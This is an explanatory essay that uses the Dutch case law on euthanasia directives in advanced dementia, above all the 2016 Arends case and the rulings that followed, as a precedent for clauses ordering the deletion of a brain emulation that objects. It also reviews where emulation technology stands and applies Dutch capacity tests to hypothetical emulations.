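# Dutch euthanasia directives in dementia as a precedent for deleting a brain emulation that objects

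## What a pre-scan deletion clause is and what Dutch euthanasia law allows

A pre-scan deletion clause is a condition that a person signs before their brain is scanned, specifying when others must delete any computer model made from the scan. Such a model is called an emulation if it is detailed enough to think and act as that person would. The person whose brain was scanned is called the original.

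An emulation made after the clause was signed would remember the signing, but by the time someone wants to act on the clause, it might prefer to go on existing. No court has faced that dispute. The closest case comes from the Netherlands, where people can write an advance euthanasia directive while competent, requesting euthanasia for a time when they can no longer ask for it. In 2016 a geriatrician in The Hague ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia on the basis of such a directive, although she had more than once answered "not now" when asked whether she wanted to die. The Supreme Court left the physician unpunished in two rulings of 21 April 2020. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, considers both rulings fundamentally flawed.

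### From brain to emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three steps. Researchers first record how neurons fire in the living brain. They then map its wiring, which destroys the brain. After death, they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, the researchers build a computer model from the map and tune it until its activity matches the recordings.

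With present methods, the original dies before anyone can start the emulation, so nobody can ask the original what they meant by the clause.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that there is none. A clause about a system that "can no longer recognise" somebody only makes sense for an emulation, which had the ability to recognise that person in the first place.

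Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside the separate question of whether an emulation would be conscious. We assume here that it would be. If it were not, its objection would be output from a system that experiences nothing, and the clause would raise few questions beyond those raised by any instruction about a dead person's files.

An operator could do things with an emulation that no physician can do with a patient:

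- Copying duplicates the emulation. Both copies remember the same past and from then on go their own ways.
- Suspension stops the emulation but keeps its stored state, so that someone can restart it later from the same point.
- Deletion erases the emulation and every stored copy from which anyone could restart it.

Switching off a server is therefore not deletion, and neither is wiping one machine while a backup remains on another. The scan also counts as a stored copy. An operator could run it again, although the new emulation would know nothing about what the first one experienced.

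### Where the technology stands at the end of 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of one that researchers have mapped down to the synapse, the junction between two neurons, measures about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it, Zanichelli and colleagues counted 104 that had been fully proofread. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and mapping all their synapses is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*.

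Data for brain emulation is scarcer than computing power. The web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says a human-scale model would need one to three petabytes of memory and about 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second. No team has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The best coverage so far is about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, in recordings that last minutes or hours.

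Most of the recent news is about the fruit fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons and some fifty million synapses that walks and grooms in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that the model cannot form memories. A larger map, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, followed in September; Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Within days hobbyists had connected it to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies" and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. A wiring map records how many connections run between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how each neuron responds electrically, so modellers have to guess those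 values or fit them. Many of the demonstrations also did less than they appeared to. The fly that played a rhythm game, for example, had trained on a single track and could not manage others.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* forecasts that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, but that mouse and human emulations would take enormous investment. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades off. These estimates come from a field of fewer than 500 people, by Zanichelli and colleagues' count, and some of them have a financial stake in it. For example, Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, holds equity in Eon Systems.

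Some organisations already preserve brains after death in the hope of later revival, and a few of their contracts set conditions for destroying what they store. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work in this field. The respondents thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but they disagreed on whether it would really bring the person back.

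### An example clause and three situations

Suppose the original signs this before the scan:

> If my emulation can no longer recognise my children, or is put to work I would have refused, delete it.

The sentence contains two different triggers. One is losing the ability to recognise one's children, a change in the emulation's mind much like dementia in a patient. The other is being put to unwelcome work, which other people could do to an emulation that is perfectly well. The clause also doesn't specify what should happen if the emulation disagrees.

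In situation A, the emulation is healthy. Its operator has used it for work the original would have refused, so the second trigger has occurred. The emulation knows about the clause, understands what deletion means, and objects to being deleted.

In Situation B, the emulation is damaged. It no longer recognises the children and cannot follow a discussion of its own deletion. When someone raises the subject, it says "not now". The damage may have been there from the start. The Eon fly has never been able to form a memory, and the first human emulations could easily start out with gaps too.

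In Situation C, the scan is in storage and nobody has ever run it, so there is no emulation to object. Read literally, the clause does not apply yet, because both triggers require a running emulation. If the original had left an instruction to erase the scan, following it would not override anyone's present wishes.

B is the closest to the Dutch case. A has no real counterpart in a nursing home, because a physician would not rely on an old directive when a patient understands the question and refuses. C resembles a patient who has never woken up, though even that comparison overstates the likeness, because the scan has had no experiences at all.

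### The Dutch rule: a crime with an exemption

Dutch law prohibits euthanasia by default. Under article 293 of the Criminal Code, anyone who intentionally ends another person's life at that person's express and earnest request faces up to twelve years in prison or a fine. The request only makes the offence less serious. Killing on request has been a separate crime since 1886, with a maximum sentence of twelve years instead of fifteen, as a lecturer explained in the University of Cambridge's *Voluntary Euthanasia and Assisted Dying* (2015).

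Under the second paragraph of article 293, a physician commits no punishable offence if they meet the due care criteria of the Euthanasia Act, in force since 2002, and report the death to the municipal pathologist. This exemption does not cover a spouse or nurse who does the same thing for the same reasons. Buijsen describes the Act as largely a codification of earlier case law, in which courts had excused physicians whose duty to protect life conflicted with their duty to relieve suffering and respect a patient's wishes. A draft bill in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting* would take euthanasia by physicians out of the Criminal Code and leave the Euthanasia Act otherwise unchanged, but the offence was still in the Code in 2026.

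The Act also does not give patients a right to euthanasia. A physician may refuse even when the case meets every criterion (Government of the Netherlands, *Is euthanasia allowed*). The example clause ends with an order, "delete it", but a Dutch directive cannot compel a physician to act. At most, it gives a willing physician permission.

### The six criteria and article 2(2)

The six criteria in article 2(1) of the Act presuppose a patient with decisional capacity, the ability to understand a particular decision, weigh it and express a choice about it. Article 2(2) covers patients who have lost that capacity. In the English text of the Act, Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Wet toetsing levensbeëindiging op verzoek en hulp bij zelfdoding*, it sets four conditions: the patient is at least sixteen, can no longer express his will, was capable of a reasonable appraisal of his own interests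 before that, and made a written declaration asking for his life to end. If all four hold, the physician "may comply", and the six criteria apply *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes).

The text does not make clear which changes are necessary. According to the legislative history, the criteria apply as far as the facts of the situation allow. The Royal Dutch Medical Association concluded in 2012 that a physician still needed some confirmation from the patient, in words or behaviour. The regional review committees, which examine every reported euthanasia after the death, disagreed. Their current guidance, Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *EuthanasieCode* (2026), rejects any duty to ask such a patient whether they now wish to live or die, on the ground that people write directives for the time when they can no longer answer. The table compares the ordinary criteria with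 the committees' adapted version, which incorporates the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in the criminal case.

| Criterion | The patient asks in person | The physician relies on a directive |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The physician is satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered. | The physician is satisfied that the patient wrote the directive voluntarily and after careful thought, that it covers the present situation, and that nothing the patient says or does stands in the way. |
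| Suffering | The physician is satisfied that the suffering is unbearable and will not improve. | The same applies. The patient must be suffering unbearably now; being in the situation that the directive describes is not enough. |
| Information | The physician has explained the patient's condition and outlook. | The patient knew enough when writing the directive. The physician still tries to discuss it as far as the illness allows. |
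| Alternatives | Physician and patient conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative. | The physician decides in the light of medical opinion and of what the patient wrote and said earlier. |
| Second opinion | At least one independent physician sees the patient and reports in writing on the first four criteria. | The same applies, and the physician will usually also consult an independent expert on the disease. |
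| Execution | The physician ends the patient's life with due medical care. | The same applies. The physician also prepares for irrational or unpredictable behaviour, if necessary with a sedative beforehand. |

The directive replaces only the patient's spoken request. The physician must still establish that the patient is suffering and consult a second physician. Much of what the physician would have learned from the patient has to come instead from the medical file, the family and other carers, so the committees place great value on conversations held while the patient could still talk.

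Patients can write a directive in their own words, without a notary, and it never expires. But the regional euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) note that doubt grows with a directive's age, and that a personal text generally carries more weight than a printed form. They also want the author to describe, as concretely as possible, the circumstances in which euthanasia should take place. "Can no longer recognise my children" meets that standard reasonably well, but "work I would have refused" meets it badly because somebody else has to work out what the original would have refused.

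Regional committees review euthanasia after it has been carried out and do not approve it in advance. The physician sends a report through the municipal pathologist to one of five committees, each of which includes a lawyer, a physician and an ethicist. The committees have no questions about roughly 95% of reports. If a committee finds that the physician broke one of the criteria, it must inform the prosecution service and the health inspectorate. There were 10,341 reports in 2025, or 5.97% of all deaths, according to the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2026), a letter to parliament.

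### In what sense this is a precedent

Dutch euthanasia directives are not a legal precedent for deleting an emulation. No court has ruled on an emulation, and Dutch euthanasia law does not cover software. The Act provides for patients and physicians, and article 293 protects the life of "another", so a judge would first have to hold that an emulation is somebody. Until a court or legislature does so, deletion would presumably be a matter of data and contract law, and the emulation's objection would have no legal standing.

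The reasons behind the rules might carry over, but each has to be checked separately, because some depend on facts about patients that may not hold for emulations.

Under Dutch law, only the patient can request euthanasia. Not even a parent or legal representative can make the request on the patient's behalf (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, *Euthanasia in the Netherlands*). A directive meets this rule when the patient can no longer ask, because the patient wrote it. The same reasoning applies to the pre-scan deletion clause only if the original and the emulation are the same person, and McKenzie and colleagues' respondents were divided on whether they are. If they are two people, the clause is one person's request for the death of another, which Dutch law does not accept from anyone.

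The suffering criterion raises a separate problem, even if the signer and the emulation are the same person. Neither trigger in the example clause mentions suffering. An emulation could fail to recognise the children and be content, or do the hated work and no longer mind it. A Dutch physician acting on a directive worded this way would still have to establish that the patient was suffering unbearably at the time.

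## The 2016 case and the five rulings on it

The patient in the Dutch case, born in 1941, had seen her mother and three brothers develop dementia. Her mother spent twelve years in an institution before she died. The patient started becoming forgetful in 2007, and a geriatrician diagnosed her with Alzheimer's disease in September 2012.

A review committee, two disciplinary boards, a criminal court and the Supreme Court ruled on her death. They disagreed much more about the law than about the facts. The central disciplinary board for healthcare's decision, *Beslissing in de zaak onder nummer C2018.352* (Centraal Tuchtcollege voor de Gezondheidszorg, 2019), gives the fullest account with dates and reprints the regional board's findings.

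### The two versions of the directive

On 20 October 2012 the patient signed a euthanasia request and attached a handwritten clause about dementia. She signed shortly before her diagnosis according to an English version of the first ruling, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Decisionally incompetent patient without a clear advance directive*, but after it according to the boards' dates. In the clause she asked to receive euthanasia while she was "still to some degree decisionally competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband.

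On 13 January 2015 she replaced the clause with a typed version, in which she wanted euthanasia "when I myself think the time is ripe". She also changed the closing sentence. In 2012 she had trusted that she might be "voluntarily" euthanised once her life had reached the state she described, and in 2015 she trusted that it would happen "at my request". The rest stayed almost the same. In both versions she wrote that she absolutely did not want to live in an institution for elderly people with dementia, that she had seen her mother's years there up close, and that she wanted a dignified farewell from the people she loved. Her general practitioner considered her capable of the decision both times.

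Read literally, neither version of the directive covered her situation in April 2016. The first required some remaining capacity, which she had lost by then, and the second required her own judgement that the time had come. The revision had also removed the only concrete condition, no longer being able to live at home, from the sentence requesting euthanasia. On the other hand, a directive is of little use if it works only while its author can still ask in person, and the fact that she wrote two suggests she meant them to apply after that.

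Pijnakker (2022) puts part of the blame on the patient's earlier care in *In vertrouwen*, a doctoral thesis on euthanasia and dementia. The general practitioner discussed the directives with the patient but did not point out what her wording would mean once she could no longer ask for euthanasia. When the general practitioner asked how she was doing, she always said things were fine, and she never asked for euthanasia to go ahead.

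A pre-scan deletion clause could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the original writes "delete my emulation when I think it is time". The original dies during scanning, so "I" can only mean the emulation. The clause would then depend on a request from the emulation, and an emulation that objects has not made one. The example clause avoids this problem because it names two events and does not require anyone to choose the moment.

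### What she said at home and in the nursing home

The disease progressed faster during 2015. She slept badly, phoned people at night and did not always recognise her husband. By December she was spending five days a week in day care at the nursing home. In January 2016 her husband told the general practitioner that she constantly said she wanted to die towards the end of the day, then added "but not yet" a few minutes later. A week later the general practitioner asked her about euthanasia and found that she no longer knew what it meant. After an explanation she thought it went too far. When the general practitioner brought up admission to a nursing home, she answered "OK, maybe then".

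She moved to a closed ward on 3 March. During the intake interview her husband asked the physician there, a specialist in elderly care, to perform euthanasia on the basis of the directive. The physician then observed her for long periods, filmed her and spoke with her repeatedly.

The physician noted several answers the patient gave to direct questions. On 8 March the patient seemed to recognise that she had dementia. When asked whether she wanted to go on living with it, she said yes, and repeated several times that she did not want to die. Two days later she said she would want to be dead if she became ill, "but not yet". On 29 March she laughed the question off and said it was not that bad yet.

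Her carers, however, reported that she said she wanted to die about twenty times a day, and one added that this always happened when she was under stress. She cried, quarrelled with other residents and banged on doors until her hands hurt. At night she wandered the corridors looking for her husband. In early April she complained and wept on camera and said at least twice that she wanted to die. A week later she told a carer that she could not go on.

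The physician concluded that the patient no longer understood her illness and that her statements expressed the emotion of the moment, not a decision about living or dying. The physician also found no signs that the patient was getting used to the home. She later told the central board that her team managed to give residents an acceptable life on the ward in 99% of cases, but not in this one. Two independent physicians, one of them a psychiatrist, visited the patient in April and agreed that the case met all the due care criteria. Buijsen notes, however, that one physician who gave evidence had found the patient cheerful.

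The words "not now" in Situation B come from this patient, but the case for deleting an emulation that said only "not now" would be weaker than the case for ending her life. She also said many times that she wanted to die, and she was plainly distressed. An operator who cited the Dutch case to justify deleting a damaged but contented emulation would be leaving out those statements and her distress.

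### The death on 22 April 2016

The physician agreed on the date with the family and the ward staff, without telling the patient. According to the health inspectorate, the patient was still planning that day to go out for dinner with her family that evening.

The patient's husband, daughter, son-in-law and sister were present. The physician put a sedative in the patient's coffee after discussing this with the husband and daughter. The physician later explained to the review committee that the patient would probably have refused it if asked. About 45 minutes later the patient was still awake, so the physician injected more. An ambulance nurse then needed about fifteen minutes to insert a drip, because the patient's veins were difficult to find. The patient barely reacted to the pain, but at one point she pulled back. When the physician began injecting thiopental, an anaesthetic, the patient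 sat up. Her relatives laid her down again and held her, and the physician quickly administered the rest.

Buijsen calls the 2016 case the Dormicum case, after the brand name of the sedative, and Pijnakker calls it the Arends case, after the physician, Marinou Arends, who gave up her anonymity once the proceedings were over. In a television interview in June 2020, Arends said that she would do the same again. She also said that some confirmation from the patient would have been a relief, and that she had to act without it.

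### The review committee's judgment

The physician reported the death, as the law requires. The review committee found in judgment 2016-85 that she had not met two of the six criteria, those on the request and on how the euthanasia was medically carried out. After some initial questions, it accepted that she could reasonably consider the patient's suffering unbearable.

The committee saw two ways to read the 2015 clause. The patient might have meant it to replace a spoken request, or she might have assumed that she would ask for euthanasia herself when the time came. The words "at my request" supported the second reading, as did the requirement of some remaining capacity in the 2012 version. Because death is irreversible, the committee thought the physician should have been cautious and followed the second, narrower reading. Under that reading, Article 2(2), the provision on written directives,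 did not apply. The patient had never asked in person either, so the committee found no valid request.

Pijnakker objects that the patient's underlying intention was clear even if her sentences were not. She quotes the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who argued that a text can have more than one possible reading and still be clear, because there may be convincing grounds for preferring one of them. Buijsen is less sure about the intention, because no appeal court re-examined the facts and so nobody knows why the patient added words about timing and personal choice in 2015. The committee's caution seems reasonable to us given that gap, but it leaves the second directive with almost no function, since a patient who can still ask in person does not need one.

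### The two disciplinary boards

The committee sent its judgment to the health inspectorate and the Public Prosecution Service, and both opened investigations. The inspectorate acted first, bringing a disciplinary complaint with eleven points in February 2018. On 24 July 2018 the regional board in The Hague upheld nine of them in full and one in part, and reprimanded the physician.

The regional board set a stricter standard for wording than the committee had. It held that a physician may use a directive only if it allows a single reading, with in principle no room for interpretation. This directive failed because it made the patient's own future request decisive, not her admission to the nursing home. Even with advanced dementia, the board said, she could have removed the doubt by asking to die clearly, consistently and persistently, in words or behaviour, shortly before the euthanasia,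 but her statements kept changing and fell far short of that standard.

The board also held that the physician should at least have tried to talk with her about the plan and the sedative. It drew on the ordinary Dutch rules for medical treatment, including compulsory treatment, which require a doctor to first seek the patient's consent in terms the patient can follow. The board recognised that a patient might refuse during such a conversation, and that a refusal would sometimes, though not always, mean abandoning the euthanasia.

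Both sides argued the case again before the central board, which on 19 March 2019 reduced the reprimand to a warning, the lightest measure available. The board started from the review committee's opinion and agreed that the directives did not make clear when the patient wanted to die, but it was more sympathetic to the physician's reading. It reasoned that some interpretation is unavoidable because patients write directives without legal help, and it thought it not unlikely that the physician had understood the patient correctly. But two readings remained possible, and the board held that the physician should not have gone ahead with that much doubt. Pijnakker writes that the central board accepted nursing home admission as the decisive moment. The text of the decision does not support this, because the board found the directives unclear on that point.

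The central board admitted that talking to a fully incapacitated patient seems to serve little purpose, but it still required the physician to try, because trying is part of careful practice. The board counted her wide consultation in her favour and considered that she had fallen short only to a limited extent.

### The criminal trial

This was the first criminal trial of a physician for euthanasia since the Euthanasia Act took effect. The prosecutors wanted a ruling on the law. In the Public Prosecution Service's statement *Doctor in euthanasia case found guilty but no sanction imposed* (2019), they assumed that the physician had acted with the best intentions. The statement's title describes what they asked for, not what the court decided. Pijnakker lists the questions they raised, one of which applies to the emulation almost word for word: may a person of sound mind protect themselves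 against their later, demented self, or does the demented patient deserve protection against their own earlier will?

Accounts of the charges differ. In a blog post, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, Asscher and van de Vathorst write that the court acquitted the physician of murder. Buijsen gives the main charge as ending life on request, with murder as the alternative. The outcome fits Buijsen's account. According to the ministers' letter to parliament of 2 July 2020 (Tweede Kamer, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, 2020), the District Court of The Hague found that the physician had ended the patient's life at her request, which is the offence in article 293, but had met every due care criterion. This was a discharge, not an acquittal, because the court considered the act proven but not punishable. Murder was at issue because the prosecutors argued that a failed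 directive left no request at all, and intentional, premeditated killing without a request is murder.

On 11 September 2019, the court rejected the prosecutors' argument. The prosecutors had treated the "express and serious desire" in the Criminal Code as the same thing as the "voluntary and well-considered request" in the Euthanasia Act. The court held that the first phrase determines which crime the physician has committed, while the second is part of the test for the exemption.

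The court then found the directive clear enough. If the patient had wanted euthanasia only while she could choose the moment herself, the directive would only have announced a later request, but the evidence showed that she had meant more than that. Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) explain in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* that this evidence came from repeated conversations with her general practitioner, her geriatrician, her husband and her daughter. She might have preferred to choose the moment while she still could, but given those conversations, the court had no doubt about what she wanted once a nursing home became necessary.

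The court ruled that the physician did not have to check whether the patient still wished to die, because the Act contains no such duty and a patient in her condition could not give a meaningful answer. Under the medical profession's own guidelines, the physician should have tried to check, but the court considered those guidelines stricter than the law. *Uitspraak euthanasiezaak vraagt om hoger beroep* (Reformatorisch Dagblad, 2019) also quotes the court as saying that letting someone who had become incapacitated revoke a valid earlier request would conflict with the purpose of the Act. The newspaper, which wanted the prosecutors to appeal, took this to mean that nothing the patient said or did on 22 April still mattered.

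That passage is the part of the five rulings most useful to an operator who wants to delete an emulation over its objection. It would still help only in situation B, because the emulation in situation A has not become incapacitated.

An operator would also have trouble using the court's method of interpretation. The court could interpret the directive in light of the patient's years of conversations with people who could testify. The emulation may be the best witness to what the original meant, since it remembers signing the clause, but it also has the most to lose from the answer.

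### How the case reached the Supreme Court

The Public Prosecution Service (2019) disagreed with the judgment but recognised what a burden the case had become for the physician. It announced on 26 September 2019 that it would not appeal, as the minister confirmed in answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Instead, it asked the Procurator General at the Supreme Court to bring an "appeal in cassation in the interest of the law", a procedure that lets the Supreme Court settle a legal question after a case has ended. The Procurator General, Jos Silvis, brought two such appeals on 17 December 2019, one against the criminal judgment and one against the central board's decision. These official documents differ from the account of Buijsen, who writes that the prosecutors and the defendant chose a "leap-frog appeal", skipping the Court of Appeal.

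According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019), a judgment under this procedure has no legal consequences for the parties, and the lower judgment continues to apply to them. The physician therefore ran no further risk of punishment. For the same reason, her disciplinary warning presumably remained in force, although Asscher and van de Vathorst write that the Supreme Court nullified it.

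### The two judgments of 21 April 2020

In the criminal case (ECLI:NL:HR:2020:712), the Supreme Court upheld the District Court's judgment. According to the court's English summary (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, 2020), a physician may act on a written request when advanced dementia has left the patient unable to express their will. The request must specifically ask for euthanasia in that situation. The physician may look beyond its wording to other circumstances that show what the patient intended. The physician does not need spoken confirmation from a patient who can no longer give it, but must watch for behaviour or statements that count against carrying out the request.

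The Court also corrected the reasoning behind the murder charge. Buijsen reports that, under the ruling, a physician who fails the first due care criterion has not necessarily killed without the patient's "express and serious desire". A physician who relies on a defective directive can therefore lose the exemption without being guilty of murder. The Court added that criminal judges should be restrained when assessing a physician's medical actions. Prosecutors have since said that, with some exceptions, they will not prosecute when the only dispute is about how the euthanasia was medically carried out.

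In the disciplinary case (ECLI:NL:HR:2020:713), the Court quashed the central board's decision in the interest of the law because the board had considered itself bound by the review committee's opinion when it should have formed its own, and had left too little room for interpreting the directive. The second criticism fits the regional board better, since the central board had accepted that some interpretation was unavoidable. But both boards had based their decisions on the ambiguity that remained. The Supreme Court did not, because in its view the patient had clearly designated her move to a nursing home as the moment for euthanasia. The absence of a request while she could still make one did not make the directive any less explicit.

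Buijsen objects mainly that the Court based its criminal judgment entirely on what ministers and members of parliament had said about the bill some twenty years earlier. The Court did not mention fundamental rights, although the Procurator General had raised them repeatedly. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect vulnerable people from a death they have not chosen freely and with full understanding, while article 8 protects a person's choice of how and when to die. Buijsen thinks the Court may have reached the right interpretation but failed to show that it was right.

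His criticism matters for emulations too. The Court could cite a parliament that had discussed dementia and meant the Act to cover it. No parliament has discussed what a person may decide in advance for an emulation, so that part of the Court's reasoning can't be applied to emulations. A judgment based on the competing rights would have been easier to apply.

The table shows how the five bodies answered the main questions.

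| Body | Was the directive clear enough? | Did her present wishes have to be checked? | Was the killing carried out with due care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review committee, 2016 | No. It allowed two readings, and the physician should have followed the narrower one. | She had to ask for euthanasia herself, because no clear directive replaced a spoken request. | No. The physician gave the sedative secretly and did not stop when the patient reacted. |
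| Regional disciplinary board, July 2018 | No. A directive must allow only one reading. | Yes. The physician had to try to discuss the plan with her. | No, because nobody tried to tell her about the euthanasia or the sedative. |
| Central disciplinary board, March 2019 | No, although the physician's reading was understandable. | Yes, the physician had to make an attempt. | No, but the physician fell short only to a limited extent. |
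| District Court, September 2019 | Yes, when read in context. | No. The Act contains no such duty. | Yes. |
| Supreme Court, April 2020 | Yes. The physician may look beyond the wording. | No spoken confirmation was needed, but the physician had to watch for signs against the request. | The District Court made no error in finding that it was. |

The practice remained rare. The ministers counted about two cases a year since 2012 in which a physician ended the life of a patient with advanced dementia on the basis of a directive. Two of the 6,361 reports in 2019 were such cases. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands concluded that the answer in such cases "will never be self-evident".

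### Did she resist?

Two of the patient's movements are at issue. She pulled back while the nurse was inserting the drip, and she sat up during the injection of thiopental. The word "resistance" comes from the physician, who wrote in her report that the patient woke up and put up physical resistance. When the review committee questioned the physician, she said she had meant the sitting up. She had not taken it as a sign that the patient might no longer want euthanasia, and she considered anything the patient expressed at that moment irrelevant because the patient lacked capacity.

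The committee found that the physician had failed to consider whether the patient was objecting to the drip and the needle. It did not find that she was refusing to die. Someone who cannot understand euthanasia may still know that she does not want a needle in her arm, and the committee thought the physician should have stopped to consider this, however hard the reaction was to interpret. It also wanted physicians to avoid anything that might suggest coercion, as relatives holding a patient down does.

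Pijnakker sees a contradiction here, because nobody expected the patient to agree to the euthanasia, yet the committee in effect required her to accept every step of it without protest. Pijnakker compares her to a child who instinctively struggles against a medical instrument. That is a fair comparison for her reaction to the needle, but it doesn't answer the committee's complaint that the physician never considered the question.

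The regional board considered the movements separately and rejected that part of the complaint. The patient might have been startled, or might have reacted physically to the needle or the drugs, so the physician did not have to read the movements as a refusal. The board said that it could give no definite answer and could not establish that the reaction was anything more than physical or startled. The central board adopted this reasoning. Neither board found that the movements were a reflex, only that the inspectorate had not shown they were more than that. In their letter, the ministers go a little further than the boards and conclude that a physician need not stop the euthanasia because of such a reaction.

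Both movements also came after two doses of a sedative, so they are poor evidence of what she wanted. The physician had given the first dose partly to prevent resistance, and the patient did not know what was about to happen, so she had no real opportunity to refuse that day.

When asked afterwards, the physician said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had told her beforehand that she did not want to die. The regional board called this position wrong in general, and especially wrong when the directive was so inadequate. It held that patients with dementia keep the right to refuse euthanasia, and that even a good directive cannot override behaviour that conflicts with it. The central board let this finding stand without discussing it further.

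The Supreme Court's summary contains no finding on what the movements meant and no mention of the physician's remark, and the ministers report no ruling on either in their account of the judgments. The Court said more generally that a physician must take into account that a patient may behave irrationally or unpredictably during the procedure, and that this can be a reason to give medication beforehand. This advice about preparation does not cover what to do when a patient sits up halfway through, and does not permit the physician to continue whatever the patient says. Buijsen thinks the criminal judgment clearly favoured the physician's view of such statements. The Court requires physicians to watch for signs against the request. That duty seems hard to reconcile with ignoring a plain "no", though the Court also held that an incapacitated patient's words do not automatically withdraw the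 directive.

With an emulation, there would be little doubt about whether an objection was just a reflex, because deletion involves no needle to flinch from. A damaged emulation might still produce words it does not understand, which is the difficulty in situation B. In situation A, the emulation understands what deletion is and refuses before anyone has begun. None of the five bodies had to judge a refusal like that.

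## Whether the emulation can still decide for itself

Under Dutch law, a written directive can replace a present request only once the patient can no longer form and express a will about ending their life. Until then, the directive can at most support or clarify what the patient is asking for now. The ministers' 2020 letter to the Tweede Kamer makes the physician responsible for finding out whether the patient can still form and express such a will.

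The Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie describe two kinds of patient for whom a directive can play this supporting role. The first can no longer put a request into words but can still nod, squeeze a hand in answer to a yes-or-no question or use a speech computer. The second can still ask for euthanasia but can no longer explain why. In both cases the physician uses earlier statements to interpret the patient's present signals. The directive cannot serve as a request if those signals amount to a refusal. If the patient objected while still able to express a will about euthanasia, the physician may treat the objection as withdrawing or changing the directive, and the euthanasia then cannot go ahead.

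Anyone who wants to carry out a pre-scan deletion clause therefore has to establish first whether the emulation still has the capacity to decide about its own deletion. If it does, it hardly matters whether a trigger has occurred, because the clause is at most evidence of what the emulation wants, and the operator can ask the emulation directly.

### Who counts as unable to express a will

The Act applies to patients who can no longer express their will, and lawyers disagree about which patients that covers. Buijsen points out that one sentence of the Act sets two different conditions. The patient must have been able to appraise their interests when writing the directive, but must now be unable to express a will. Read literally, the second condition covers only deeply comatose patients. The woman in the 2016 case would not have met it, since she told people what she wanted many times a day.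 On the broader reading, a patient who has lost decisional capacity meets the condition, no matter how much they still say.

Buijsen attributes the literal reading to the prosecutors, the inspectorate and both disciplinary boards, and the broader one to the physician. In court, the prosecutors took a somewhat milder position than the literal reading. They argued that a physician must check the directive with an incapacitated patient as long as the patient can make a concrete and coherent statement about wanting to live or die. This would protect many, but not all, patients who are awake and talking.

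The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) adopted the broader reading. The Act mentions only expressing a will, but the Court's English summary describes a patient who is "no longer capable of forming and expressing their will". Adding "forming" allowed the Court to include a patient who still expresses many wishes but can no longer form one about euthanasia.

Buijsen objects, partly on grounds of method, that the Court relied only on parliamentary records. In his view, a statute is a public text, so its drafters' intentions do not settle its meaning. He thinks the best interpretation is the one that fits the rest of the law, including the human rights that the Court left out, so a court should look beyond a single provision and its history. He also thinks the Court should have shown that its reading protects vulnerable people while still letting people exercise the right to choose their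 own death in practice.

The broader reading can be defended without parliamentary records. Dutch law also requires unbearable suffering, and according to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, a patient in a coma in principle experiences none. If only comatose patients could rely on a directive, nearly all of them would fail the suffering requirement, and the provision on directives would be almost useless.

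The dispute makes no difference in situation A, because an emulation that understands and answers the question can express its will on either reading. But in situation B, an emulation that says "not now" has expressed a will on the literal reading, and the clause cannot replace it. On the reading that prevailed, those words may not amount to a decision, although anyone considering deletion still has to take them into account.

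### How physicians test capacity

The review committees use a four-part test from a 1988 article by Appelbaum and Grisso on consent to medical treatment. The table applies the test to the two emulations.

| The patient can... | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| communicate intelligibly about the request | It discusses the clause and says that it does not want to be deleted. | It says "not now" but cannot follow the discussion. |
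| understand the relevant information about their condition and outlook | It knows that it is an emulation and what the operator intends to do. | It does not take in an explanation of the damage. |
| grasp their situation, the consequences of euthanasia and the alternatives | It understands that deletion leaves nothing to restart, and can compare this with suspension or different work. | It shows no sign of telling deletion apart from being switched off for the night. |
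| make clear why they want euthanasia | It explains why it wants to go on existing. | It gives no reason, or a different one each time. |

The capacity test does not require a body. A physician carries it out mainly by talking with the patient, so a psychiatrist could ask an emulation much the same questions. The operator would first need to explain the emulation's situation to it, because a newly started emulation might believe that it is the original waking up after an operation. That mistake would come from missing information and should not be counted as a lack of capacity.

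Physicians judge capacity separately for each decision. A patient may be able to decide about euthanasia but not about money, and their capacity can change over time. The first trigger in the example clause concerns a different ability from the capacity to decide about deletion. An emulation might have lost the ability to recognise faces, including its children's, and still understand what deletion is. The trigger would have occurred, but under the Dutch rule the clause could not replace the emulation's own decision.

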